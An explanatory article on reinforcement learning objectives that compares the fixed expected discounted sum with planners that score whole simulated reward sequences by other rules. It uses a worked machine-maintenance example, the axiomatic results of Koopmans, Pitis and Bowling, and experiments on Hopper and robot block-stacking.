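# Planning with simulated rollouts for any objective over rewards, compared with fixed discounting in reinforcement learning

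## Rewards, discounting and planning with a model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns what to do from the numerical rewards its actions bring. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the goal as maximising a cumulative reward. Rewards can be accumulated in many ways, but most of the field gives each reward a weight that shrinks the longer the reward takes to arrive, adds up the weighted rewards, and averages over everything that might happen. An agent with a simulator of its surroundings can instead try each plan in simulation and use the whole sequence of predicted rewards to rank the plans by their total, their lowest reward, their steadiness, or any other rule its designers can write as a calculation. Explaining the difficulties this creates requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and control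 engineering.

### A machine that wears out

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Take a workshop machine that is either good or worn each morning. Its owner can run it or service it.

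| State | Action | Probability | Reward | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 0.8 | 4 | Good |
| Good | Run | 0.2 | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Run | 0.7 | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Run | 0.3 | −10 (breakdown) | Good, after overnight repair |
| Either | Service | 1 | −1 | Good |

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "run when good, service when worn". Five days under this policy might bring the rewards 4, 4, −1, 4, 4. Such a sequence r1, r2, ..., rH is a reward trajectory, here with H = 5. The return is the sum of its rewards, which comes to 15 if every day counts the same. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, the return becomes

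G = r1 + γ r2 + γ² r3 + ... + γ^(H−1) rH,

and γ = 0.9 brings the same five days down to about 12.3.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, Murphy (2024) gives the discount factor γ two roles. It keeps the return of an endless process finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at the next step. With daily steps, γ = 0.9 would therefore suit an owner who expects to stay in business for about ten more days. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

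The expected discounted sum is "standard" only in the sense of common practice. *RT-HCP* (2025), a paper on learning directly on robots, states it as the objective of reinforcement learning without further comment, which is typical. But the same paper lets γ go up to and including 1, as does *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, and at γ = 1 there is no discounting at all. Murphy notes that a designer who knows the length of the task in advance can simply set γ = 1. For tasks without an end, some researchers drop the sum and maximise the average reward per step. (Under the policy above, the machine earns about 3.17 a day in the long run.)

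### Values and bootstrapping

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. In the workshop, with γ = 0.9 and a policy of servicing the machine when it is worn, the value is 32.4 for a good machine and 28.1 for a worn one.

That algebra uses the probabilities in the table, and an agent that does not know them has to estimate the values from experience. It could record the complete return after every visit to a state and take the average, but then it would learn nothing until the outcome was complete, and some processes never end. The usual shortcut is bootstrapping: the agent takes one step and uses its own current estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the future. Murphy writes the rule, temporal-difference learning, as

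V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)],

where s is the state, r the reward, s′ the next state and η a small step size.

Suppose the agent estimates the value of a good machine at 30 and a worn one at 20. It runs a good machine, earns 4, and finds the machine worn the next morning. That day's result gives a value of 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, which is 8 below the old estimate. With η = 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way, to 29.2. This is further from the true value of 32.4, partly because the day's outcome was unlucky and partly because 20 was too low an estimate for the worn state. Over many days the luck averages out, and the estimate for the worn state improves as it is updated too.

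This update includes both the discount factor and the decision to add rewards together. The number 32.4 doesn't show how bad the worst day is likely to be, or how much the return varies from month to month. An owner who starts to care more about breakdowns than about average profit needs different numbers, and the agent has to learn them. The shortcut depends on the fact that the discounted return from today equals today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow. The Bellman equation is this relation written for expected values. Many other ways of scoring a reward trajectory do not split so simply.

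### Models, rollouts and the planning loop

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the MDP. With a model, the agent can return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions. In the real workshop, nobody can return to the morning before a breakdown and service the machine. The model may be known from the start, as with the rules of chess, or the agent may have to learn it from data. For a process as small as the workshop, the agent can learn the model by counting. If it ran a good machine on 50 days and found it worn on 10 of the mornings after, it estimates the probability of wear at 10/50, or 0.2. Larger problems need function approximation, now mostly with neural networks.

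A rollout is one simulated future that the agent produces by running the model forward under a candidate plan. For example, if the machine starts out worn and the plan is "run, run, run", one rollout might give rewards of 4, 4, −10 and another −10, 4, 4. About one in three rollouts gives 4, 4, 4.

Model-predictive control is the standard way for an agent to act on rollouts. It is a loop:

1. Propose a number of candidate plans from the present state. A candidate can be a fixed list of actions (an open-loop plan), or a rule that lets later actions depend on what happens (a closed-loop plan), such as "run unless worn".
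2. Simulate each candidate in the model for H steps, many times over if chance plays a part.
3. Score the predicted rewards, and pick the candidate with the best score.
4. Act on the first step of that candidate only, observe the state that really follows, and repeat from there.

Planners often use the cross-entropy method to propose candidates. As Murphy describes it, the planner draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, keeps the best few, refits the distribution to those, and draws again. *RT-HCP* classifies the method as gradient-free, meaning it needs each candidate's score but not the score's derivatives. This is a large part of why rollouts look so flexible. A designer can replace the discounted sum in step 3 with the worst reward without changing the rest of the loop.

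The planner's choice can depend on how far ahead the rollouts go. Suppose the machine is worn this morning and the score is the plain sum of rewards, averaged over rollouts. Over one day, running scores −0.2 and servicing scores −1, so running looks better. Over two days, "service, run" scores 3 and "run, run" only about 0.9. An agent that looks one day ahead will therefore keep running a worn machine until it breaks. The usual fix is to add a terminal value, an estimate of everything that comes after the last simulated step, and a learned value function is the obvious choice. Adding the discounted values from above to the one-day rollouts gives 28.1 for servicing and 26.3 for running, which is the right order. But those values are expected discounted sums, so a planner that uses them applies the standard objective to everything beyond its horizon, whatever rule it applies to the days before.

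### Planning now or training beforehand

In the loop above, the agent plans when it has to choose an action. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this decision-time planning as computing one action for the current state, after which the agent usually discards the local estimates. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored value function or policy across many states, well before it needs them, and then only uses the stored result to choose an action.

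Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, is an early example of background planning. In its simplest form, the agent takes one real step, updates its values with the result, and records the result in its model. Then it picks some states and actions it has already met, uses the model to predict what would follow, and applies the same update to the predicted results. Murphy points to two more recent systems that show how separate the model is from its use. PlaNet learned a model from images and planned with model-predictive control. Its successor, Dreamer, kept the general approach to the model but trained a policy on imagined trajectories instead. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists PlaNet and the game-playing system MuZero as notable decision-time planners.

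An agent that has a model may still be tied to a fixed objective. Dyna applies the same update, which includes γ, to real and imagined steps, and Dreamer's learning targets also contain γ. Designers could train a policy on some other score of whole rollouts, but they would have to choose the score before training, whereas a decision-time planner can be given a new one at any time. However, the planner needs computation at every step, and a robot cannot always wait for it to finish. Alver and Precup compared decision-time planning with background planning in tasks that demand fast responses. Decision-time planning did worse when both methods were in their classical versions, and as well or better in their modern versions. They measured performance by expected discounted return throughout, so their results are little evidence of how the two compare under other objectives.

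### Two kinds of score

People who want something other than a discounted sum may have either of two quite different things in mind.

A trajectory score f assigns one number to a reward trajectory. The agent computes f(r1, ..., rH) for each rollout of a plan and averages the results to estimate the expectation E[f(r1, ..., rH)]. It then picks the plan with the highest average. One example of a trajectory score is the lowest reward in the trajectory. A distribution score K assigns one number to the distribution of returns that a plan may produce. The agent computes the return of every rollout, then applies K to the whole set of returns. Examples include the variance of the returns and the other risk measures used in finance.

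A wish for "steady rewards" could mean that rewards should vary little within a rollout or that returns should vary little across rollouts, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two plans. For the first meaning, let f be the sum of a rollout's rewards minus the gap between the largest and smallest. For the second, let K be the mean of the undiscounted returns minus a tenth of their variance.

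| Plan | Rewards on two days | Average f | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0, then 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0, 0 in half the rollouts; 10, 10 in the other half | 10 | 0 |

Both plans have an average return of 10. Plan B gives the same reward every day within a rollout, but its total differs between rollouts. Plan A's rewards vary from day to day and add up to the same total every time. Someone who has to pay rent every day and someone who has to report one figure at the end of the year would both want steadiness, but the first would measure how much rewards vary within a rollout, and the second how much the total varies between rollouts.

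Trajectory scores can account for risk. If f is the square root of the total reward, plan A scores 3.2 and plan B scores 2.2 on average, so the agent avoids the gamble even though it only averages the scores of single rollouts. Variance is different because each rollout's contribution to it depends on the mean of all the others. The expected discounted sum belongs to both families, because f can be the discounted sum of one trajectory or K can be the mean of the discounted returns.

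Distribution scores also require a model that reproduces the randomness in outcomes as well as their average. Moerland and colleagues point out that a deterministic neural network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the possible next states. If a good machine has a one-in-five chance of being worn after a day's running, the network predicts a machine that is one-fifth worn, a state that never occurs. Every rollout of a fixed plan in such a model is identical, so the estimated variance of the returns is zero however risky the plan is.

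### Three positions

The first position is to keep the expected discounted sum and express anything else that matters through the rewards. An argument for scoring whole simulated reward sequences instead is that a planner already has them and can apply any f or K to them when it decides. A compromise is to keep ordinary reinforcement learning but add a summary of past rewards to the state (state augmentation), so that an agent can learn, for example, to act differently after very low rewards earlier in the day.

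Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent will stick to its plan when it replans. An agent that replans daily with an objective such as low variance may reject on Tuesday the plan it judged best on Monday, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between. The other dispute is about whether simulated rollouts are accurate and long enough to rely on, since any objective is calculated from predicted rewards.

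## The case for maximising a fixed discounted sum

The expected discounted sum is easy to compute with, and several sets of assumptions about rational preference lead to it or to a similar objective. Its supporters can accept that people care about more than totals, because the rewards can be adjusted. An owner who dreads breakdowns can score them at −30 instead of −10 without changing the rest of the method. How well this serves the owner depends on how much of what people want they can express as rewards, and on what they lose by choosing a single γ in advance.

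### Splitting the return at the first step

The split that bootstrapping relies on works because every term of the return after the first contains γ:

G = r1 + γ(r2 + γ r3 + ...) = r + γG′.

Here G′ is the return counted from tomorrow. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected return is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of G′. Because the process is Markov, that expected value depends only on tomorrow's state s′ once the policy is fixed, and V(s′) can take its place. The result is the Bellman equation:

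V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

For a good machine in the workshop, the right-hand side is 4 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 32.4 + 0.2 × 28.1), which comes to 32.4 again. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the agent takes the maximum over actions:

V*(s) = max over a of E[r + γV*(s′)].

This step also relies on the fact that, with a discounted sum, doing better from one of tomorrow's states can only improve the agent's prospects today, whatever rewards it has already received. The agent can therefore work out the best action for each state once and reuse it. Over 50 days there are about a million billion possible sequences of run-or-service decisions, but working backwards through two states and two actions takes only 200 small calculations.

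If the objective is the lowest reward, M, instead of the sum, a single trajectory still satisfies M = min(r, M′), where r is today's reward and M′ is the lowest reward from tomorrow onwards. But the equation can fail when M and M′ are replaced by their averages. For example, if today's reward is 2 and the lowest later reward is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average of M′ is 2, and min(2, 2) = 2. But M is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so its average is 1. One expected value per state is therefore not enough to calculate the average of M. The best action may also depend on the past, because once an owner has had a −10 day, another one does not lower M.

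Choosing actions by working backwards from the final step can fail to maximise an objective that penalises variance. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to collect another 0 or 1. Let the score be the mean total minus three times its variance. The best plan is to choose the opposite of whatever came first, so that the total is always 1 and the score is 1. But neither final choice has any variance on its own, so an agent working backwards collects 1 every time. Its total is then 1 or 2, and it scores only 0.75.

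### Why the estimates settle

Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easy to solve by repeated guessing. Take two different sets of value estimates, V and U, and update every state in both by putting the old estimates into the right-hand side of the equation. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel. Averaging over next states cannot produce a gap larger than the largest one already there, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Choosing the best action doesn't widen it either, because if every action's score differs by at most some amount, so do the best scores. Writing T for one such sweep,

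max over s of |TV(s) − TU(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |V(s) − U(s)|.

Mathematicians call T a contraction. If U is the set of true values, which a sweep leaves unchanged, the inequality means that each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. It also means that there is only one solution. Starting from zero in the workshop, the largest error goes from 32.4 to 29.1 and then 25.7, and it must be below 1% of its initial size after 44 sweeps. With γ = 0.99, the same guarantee takes 459 sweeps. With γ = 1, there is no guarantee, and the workshop estimates keep rising by about 3.17 per sweep.

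The same factor limits how much error accumulates. If every sweep adds an error of up to ε, their total stays below ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. This limit is important for bootstrapping because the agent always learns from estimates that are partly wrong.

The lowest reward has no such shrinking factor. A machine that earns 4 every day has a lowest reward M of 4, but the equation M = min(4, M) is also true for M = 1. An agent that starts with an estimate of 1 will never correct it.

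The contraction argument assumes a separate stored value for each state and exact averages. Temporal-difference learning can still converge with sampled outcomes if its step sizes shrink suitably. With a neural network, the guarantee no longer holds in general, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

### What the axioms support

The argument so far is about convenience. A separate line of work derives the form of the objective from conditions that reasonable preferences ought to meet.

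The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about preferences over endless streams of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. His analysis had technical gaps, including an unintended requirement that utility be bounded, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired. Two conditions carry most of the intuition:

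- **Initial-tradeoff independence.** A choice between two ways of arranging the first two periods does not depend on what comes afterwards, as long as the same things come after both.
- **Stationarity.** If two streams begin with the same item, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves the preference between them unchanged.

In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Bleichrodt and colleagues add that the ranking is complete, transitive and suitably continuous, that the first period matters, that each stream is as good as some constant stream, and that the sufficiently remote future has little influence. A person whose preferences meet all these conditions must rank streams by

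u(x1) + ρ u(x2) + ρ² u(x3) + ...

with a single discount factor ρ between 0 and 1. The utility u(x) of each period's consumption corresponds to the reward, and ρ to γ.

An owner who cares only about the worst day violates both conditions above. This owner prefers rewards of 3, 3 to 5, 1 when a run of 4s follows, but considers them equally bad when a 0 follows. Adding a −10 to the start of both streams also makes them equally bad. It is less clear that this owner is unreasonable. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model and note that observed violations have led researchers to propose other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting. Koopmans's result also concerns streams known in advance, whereas most reinforcement learning involves chance.

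Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, includes chance by starting from preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. He uses seven axioms. Four come from the standard theory of expected utility: two make the preferences a consistent ranking, independence keeps a preference intact when both options are mixed with the same third option, and continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. The other three concern planning. The agent is indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour, it ranks its later plans the same way before and after taking an action, and the influence of the distant future fades to nothing. From these Pitis derives

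U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where Π is the policy the agent follows after action a. This has the shape of the Bellman equation, but the discount Γ may differ between states and actions. It can even exceed 1 in places if there is discounting in the long run. An objective with fixed γ satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms do not imply a fixed γ.

Pitis gives an example of utilities that no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce. A walker follows a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but never climb up. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle 0 and the low 100, and Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that involve jumping down. With γ = 0.9, for example, the rewards that match the utilities of the best routes give −30 for staying high and −20 for staying in the middle, which reverses their order.

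Pitis himself gives a good reply to this by proving that, for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the same policy optimal and gives it the same value. A fixed γ therefore need not change the best behaviour. But calculating those rewards requires the utilities of optimal behaviour, which the agent was supposed to find. The rewards can also misrank suboptimal policies, which include most learned ones.

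Bowling and colleagues examine the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. They start from preferences over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity give each history a utility u. Each step's reward could then be the change in u, but calculating it might require the whole history. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that need. Putting the same event t in front of two histories A and B must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1:

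u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

The paper states this condition in terms of lotteries, so it doesn't have to assume numerical utilities. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of t on its own, the equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). This is the split G = r + γG′ again, now as a conclusion. The theorem also includes the converse, that any preferences such rewards and discounts represent satisfy all five axioms.

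Here too the discount may vary from event to event. So the two results that allow for chance support adding up rewards with some discount, but a constant γ is an extra assumption. That assumption simplifies the calculation and keeps the relative weights of any two future rewards the same as time passes, which helps an agent stick to its plans.

### Goals that rewards cannot express

Murphy notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals" and "purposes" mean. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, where a Markov reward is one that depends only on the agent's most recent experience. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward exists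 for a given task and construct one if it does.

In a simplified version of one counterexample, a traveller passes two junctions and must take opposite turnings, in either order. At the second junction, turning right must earn more if the traveller first went left, and turning left must earn more if the traveller first went right. No reward based only on the current turning can do both. Bowling and colleagues reply that the preference breaks their fifth axiom, because the first turning reverses the preference about the second. Once the state includes the first turning, it is easy to write a reward for choosing the opposite one.

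The other type of counterexample concerns states that the agent never reaches. Suppose an owner wants a policy that would service a worn machine, but the machine never wears out. A policy that would neglect a worn machine produces the same history, so the two policies earn the same rewards under any reward function. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that policies with the same outcomes are equally good. That assumption is reasonable for many tasks, though someone choosing an emergency procedure might care how it would work even if the emergency never happens.

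Limits on averages conflict with independence. Let an owner maximise monthly profit while allowing at most one expected breakdown a month.

| Plan | Profit | Expected breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 1.5 |
| C | 20 | 0 |

The owner prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But tossing a coin between A and C gives an expected profit of 35, while tossing one between B and C gives 50 and stays within the limit, with 0.75 expected breakdowns. The owner therefore prefers the toss that includes B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives fall outside their definition of a goal. An owner with a legal limit may well object that the definition is too narrow.

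The variance penalty is harder to defend. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in their two-step example to the fifth axiom, and they fix it by adding information to the state. This recovers the best policy in that example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. If the objective is the mean minus a tenth of the variance, a sure 10 scores higher than a sure 0. But a coin toss between 10 and −10 scores −10, while a coin toss between 0 and −10 scores −7.5, so the agent prefers the second gamble even though its reward is never higher and sometimes lower. A supporter of expected sums can fairly call this preference a mistake that the independence axiom rules out.

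People may also have goals that they cannot put on one scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. For example, the designer of a driverless taxi would have to decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth, even if no exchange rate seems right. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura (2022), who showed that several reward signals can express strictly more than a single signal can, but they add that this extra freedom violates at least one of their axioms.

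### Less noise and a smaller search

A designer who rejects the axioms may still want to discount, because random variation in distant rewards makes a return hard to estimate. If each reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1, a plain sum over 1,000 steps has a variance of 1,000. A discounted sum has a variance of about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 5 at γ = 0.9. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), Tessler and Mannor compare discounting to a low-pass filter that reduces noise during learning. Used this way, γ is a regulariser that makes the estimate less sensitive to noise by deliberately biasing it, so the agent optimises a slightly different objective.

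Discounting helps planners that search through sequences of actions too. As Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, explain, it makes the value function smoother and so easier to optimise. If every reward lies between 0 and R, everything after the first h steps is worth at most

γ^h R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the largest possible remainder is 3.5 after 10 steps, 1.2 after 20 and 0.05 after 50. In a deterministic environment, two plans that share their first 50 actions therefore have almost the same value, so the planner needn't look much further. It can also drop a plan early if adding the largest possible remainder would still leave that plan worse than the best one found. A plain sum over an infinite future has no such bound. The small weights on late rewards also somewhat reduce the effect of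 errors in a model's long-range predictions.

### What a fixed γ costs

Values learned with one γ apply only to that γ. The workshop values of 32.4 and 28.1 at γ = 0.9 become about 317 and 313 at γ = 0.99, and converting one pair into the other requires the original rewards and probabilities. When γ is close to 1, small changes in γ have a large effect. Pitis points out that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by over 10%.

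Researchers often describe γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond the first 100 steps, so the horizon isn't a sharp cut-off. But a reward 1,000 steps away would have to be about 23,000 times as large to match one received now. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, 1,000 steps is 20 seconds.

This does no harm if the best policy stays the same. In the workshop, the owner would service a worn machine for any γ above about 0.24 and keep running it for any γ below that. Tessler and Mannor cite David Blackwell's 1962 result that such a critical γ exists in general, and that above it the best discounted policy also maximises the total reward. But designers rarely know the critical value, and the learning algorithm may not work well with γ close enough to 1 to exceed it.

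Tessler and Mannor tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task lasts up to 1,000 steps. They trained agents with different values of γ using TD3, a standard algorithm at the time, and also tried a remedy called reward tweaking. They judged every agent on its undiscounted total reward. The scores below are averages over five training runs per setting.

| γ in training | Effective horizon (steps) | Ordinary training | Reward tweaking |
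|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 1,474 | 1,331 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |

Tessler and Mannor judged agents by undiscounted reward, yet agents trained with γ = 1 earned less than half as much as those trained with γ = 0.99. This is good evidence that discounting can help in practice even when the goal is undiscounted. But at γ = 0.97 the score collapsed, because the agents no longer looked far enough ahead. The useful range was narrow, and the best γ depended more on what the algorithm could handle than on anyone's preference about when rewards arrive.

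Reward tweaking keeps the discount and changes the rewards. The program compares pairs of past trajectory segments and learns substitute rewards under which the segment with the larger real total also has the larger discounted sum. The agent then trains on the substitutes. Such rewards always exist for a task of known length if γ is above 0, since dividing the reward at step t by γ^t cancels the discount exactly. In the Hopper runs, the method helped most at γ = 0.98 and 0.97. The gain of about 6% at 0.99 was small compared with the variation between runs, and there was no gain at γ = 1. The method also needed much more computation. Hopper was the only test apart from a small grid world, so the exact figures are weak evidence about newer algorithms.

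Tessler and Mannor mention another way to close the gap: scoring complete episodes and adjusting the policy directly. This avoids the instability of long horizons, but the agent has to run every candidate policy from start to finish, which takes a lot of experience without a simulator.

### Average reward in tasks without an end

Some researchers object to discounting in tasks that never end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues titled their 2019 paper *Discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimization problem*. One well-known argument is that ranking policies by a single number requires weighting the values of different states, and in an endless task the natural weights are the shares of time the policy spends in each state. The workshop machine is good on five days out of six, so the weighted value is 5/6 × 32.4 + 1/6 × 28.1, or 31.7. This is ten times the average daily reward of 3.17. In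 general, the weighted value equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so γ does not affect the ranking.

Supporters of discounting can reply that an agent with a separate value for each state needs no weights, because some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. The objection is stronger when the agent uses a neural network too small to act well everywhere and must trade worse decisions in some states for better ones in others. Designers could weight the states by where the agent starts, and γ would matter again, but the starting point may be of little interest in a task that runs forever.

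The alternative is to maximise the average reward per step, μ. The Bellman equation survives in a modified form,

h(s) = E[r − μ + h(s′)],

where h measures how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another. In the workshop, a worn machine is worth 4.17 less than a good one, close to the difference of 4.24 between the discounted values. The designer has no γ to choose, but the agent also loses the guaranteed shrinking of errors by γ at each sweep, and whether learning settles depends on how the states connect.

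Average reward also ignores temporary losses, so a policy that loses money for a year and then earns 3.17 a day ties with one that earns 3.17 a day from the start. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by preferring the policy whose expected running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Their comparison agrees with average reward whenever the averages differ, and it can also rank these two policies, whose averages are equal. Average reward therefore fits within the reward hypothesis as they define it, with γ(t) = 1 throughout. Other researchers are looking for replacements for the fixed γ. *AdaGamma* (2026) proposes discounts that depend on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines more general discounting with sensitivity to risk.

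## The case for scoring whole simulated reward sequences

A designer who plans with rollouts does not have to choose γ in advance, because the agent stores no values that depend on it. In the workshop model, a worn machine has a 0.3 chance of breaking down whether the owner cares about average profit, the worst day or only the current month. The owner's preferences affect only how the agent ranks the predicted results, so if those preferences change, the agent can keep the same model and change the ranking.

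### One model for many objectives

An early version of the idea appears in work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, which considers every computable explanation of its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. Di Franco (2010), in *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, approximates such an agent with a recurrent neural network that predicts its own next input, including the reward. To plan, the program samples an input from the network's prediction, feeds it back as if it had occurred, and repeats this up to a chosen horizon. It then groups the simulated futures by first action and takes the action with the highest average total reward.

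Di Franco notes that this planner easily accommodates arbitrary discounting, since the program can multiply the reward at each step by any factor. The factors needn't shrink by a constant γ and could, for example, be zero until Friday and one afterwards. But the program still adds up the weighted rewards, so this is much less general than allowing any trajectory score f. The paper leaves experiments to a sequel. The network also predicts the agent's own later actions, so each simulated future contains what the agent would probably do after its first action rather than the best it could do.

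More recently, in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) let a simulated robot arm play with six blocks without an assigned task. During play, the planner looked for regular arrangements and for situations in which several copies of the learned model disagreed. Afterwards, the planner used the same models for seven tasks that the robot had not trained on, with only the reward function changed for each task. The arm stacked three blocks in 75% of attempts, picked up and placed blocks in 90%, flipped them in 63% and threw them to a target in 32%.

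That experiment replaced the rewards themselves rather than the rule that combines them. A planner can do both, but replacing the rewards requires a model that predicts the state of the world in enough detail to calculate the new ones. If a model of the workshop predicts only daily profit, the owner can switch from maximising total profit to maximising profit on the worst day, but cannot start to penalise noise.

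A model that works for every objective may work less well on each one than a specialised model. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) used recorded behaviour to train a model for reaching goals, which only had to predict correctly how close each simulated state was to the goal. When they trained it to predict the next state instead, its state predictions became between ten and a hundred million times more accurate across four sets of tasks, but its success rate did not improve on any of them. On one set, which involves moving cubes and operating a drawer, a window and buttons, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0%. The specialised model planned better, but its predictions are of little use for minimising energy use. A designer may therefore have to choose between good performance on one kind of objective and the freedom to change objectives later.

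### The cross-entropy method with a replaceable score

Written out as code, the cross-entropy method has one line that contains the objective:

```
start with a wide distribution over lists of H actions
repeat for a few rounds:
    draw N candidate lists from the distribution
    for each candidate:
        simulate it M times, recording r1, ..., rH each time
        score = average of f(r1, ..., rH) over the M rollouts   <- objective
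    keep the few candidates with the highest scores (the elites)
    refit the distribution to the elites
take the first action of the best candidate
observe the real next state and start again
```

Suppose each action is a motor setting between −1 and 1, and the planner draws the first setting from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8. If the elites' first settings have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the planner uses a bell curve with those values in the next round. It does the same for every later step in the list. After a few rounds, most candidates resemble the ones that scored well.

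In the block-stacking environment, Sancaktar and colleagues used three rounds of 128 candidates, each 30 steps long, with ten elites per round. That is as many as 384 rollouts, or about 11,500 simulated steps, for every action the arm takes. Their improved version of the method also carries some elites over to the next round and the next time step, so it can refine a promising plan several times.

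The basic method uses scores only to choose the elite candidates, so doubling every score doesn't change the selection, and f can have jumps and corners.

Take three plans for the next four days, each with rewards that the model predicts with certainty.

| Plan | Rewards | Plain sum | Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | **10** | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 12 | **12** | 6.1 | 0 |
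| C | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 11 | 8.3 | **2** |

The plain sum picks B, the discounted sum picks A and the lowest reward picks C. The agent does not need to retrain anything to switch between them. It does not even need to simulate these plans again, because the twelve predicted rewards are enough to calculate every score in the table. (If the planner has to find its own candidates, it should repeat the search, since a search for high totals may never have tried anything like C.)

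Maximising a discounted sum also selects C when γ is between about 0.93 and 0.95, with A winning below that range and B above it. But this depends on the particular rewards. If C gave a reward of 2 every day, its lowest reward would still be the best of the three, yet its discounted sum could never exceed 8, and A would have a larger sum at every γ from 0 to 1.

The better reply is to change the rewards. If the designer replaces each reward with its square root and adds up the results, A scores 3.2, B scores 3.5 and the version of C that pays 2 every day scores 5.7. This captures much of the preference for steady income and keeps the advantages of a sum. The example is therefore weak evidence that sums cannot express what people want, but better evidence that rollouts make it easy to change the objective. A planner can adopt the square roots as easily as the minimum, while an agent that relies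 on learned values has to relearn them in both cases.

### Experiments that changed the scoring rule

Sancaktar and colleagues compared two ways of scoring plans for a robot arm that had to stack three blocks. The planner used the simulator itself as its model, so every prediction was correct, and the reward function was the same in both cases. The arm succeeded in 47% of attempts when the planner scored each plan by the sum of its rewards, and in 99% when it used only the reward at the plan's best step.

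They say the difference arises because good stacking plans are hard to find by sampling. Rewards may have to get worse before they get better, and very few random action sequences leave a block resting securely on another, though many more put it there for a moment before it falls. With made-up numbers, leaving a block on the table might bring rewards of −2, −2, −2, −2, −2, and a clumsy attempt to stack it −2, −3, −3, 0, −3. Leaving the block alone has the higher sum, −10 against −11, but the clumsy attempt has the higher best step, 0 against −2. If plans are scored by their best step, the attempt joins the elites, and later rounds and later replanning can turn it into one that holds.

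The aim under both rules was a stable tower rather than one that stands for a single step, and scoring by the best step was a better way to search for it. The discount factor had a similar role in the Hopper experiments, where a γ below 1 helped agents earn more undiscounted reward. The tower result shows that the freedom to choose f has practical value, but not that planners can satisfy unusual preferences.

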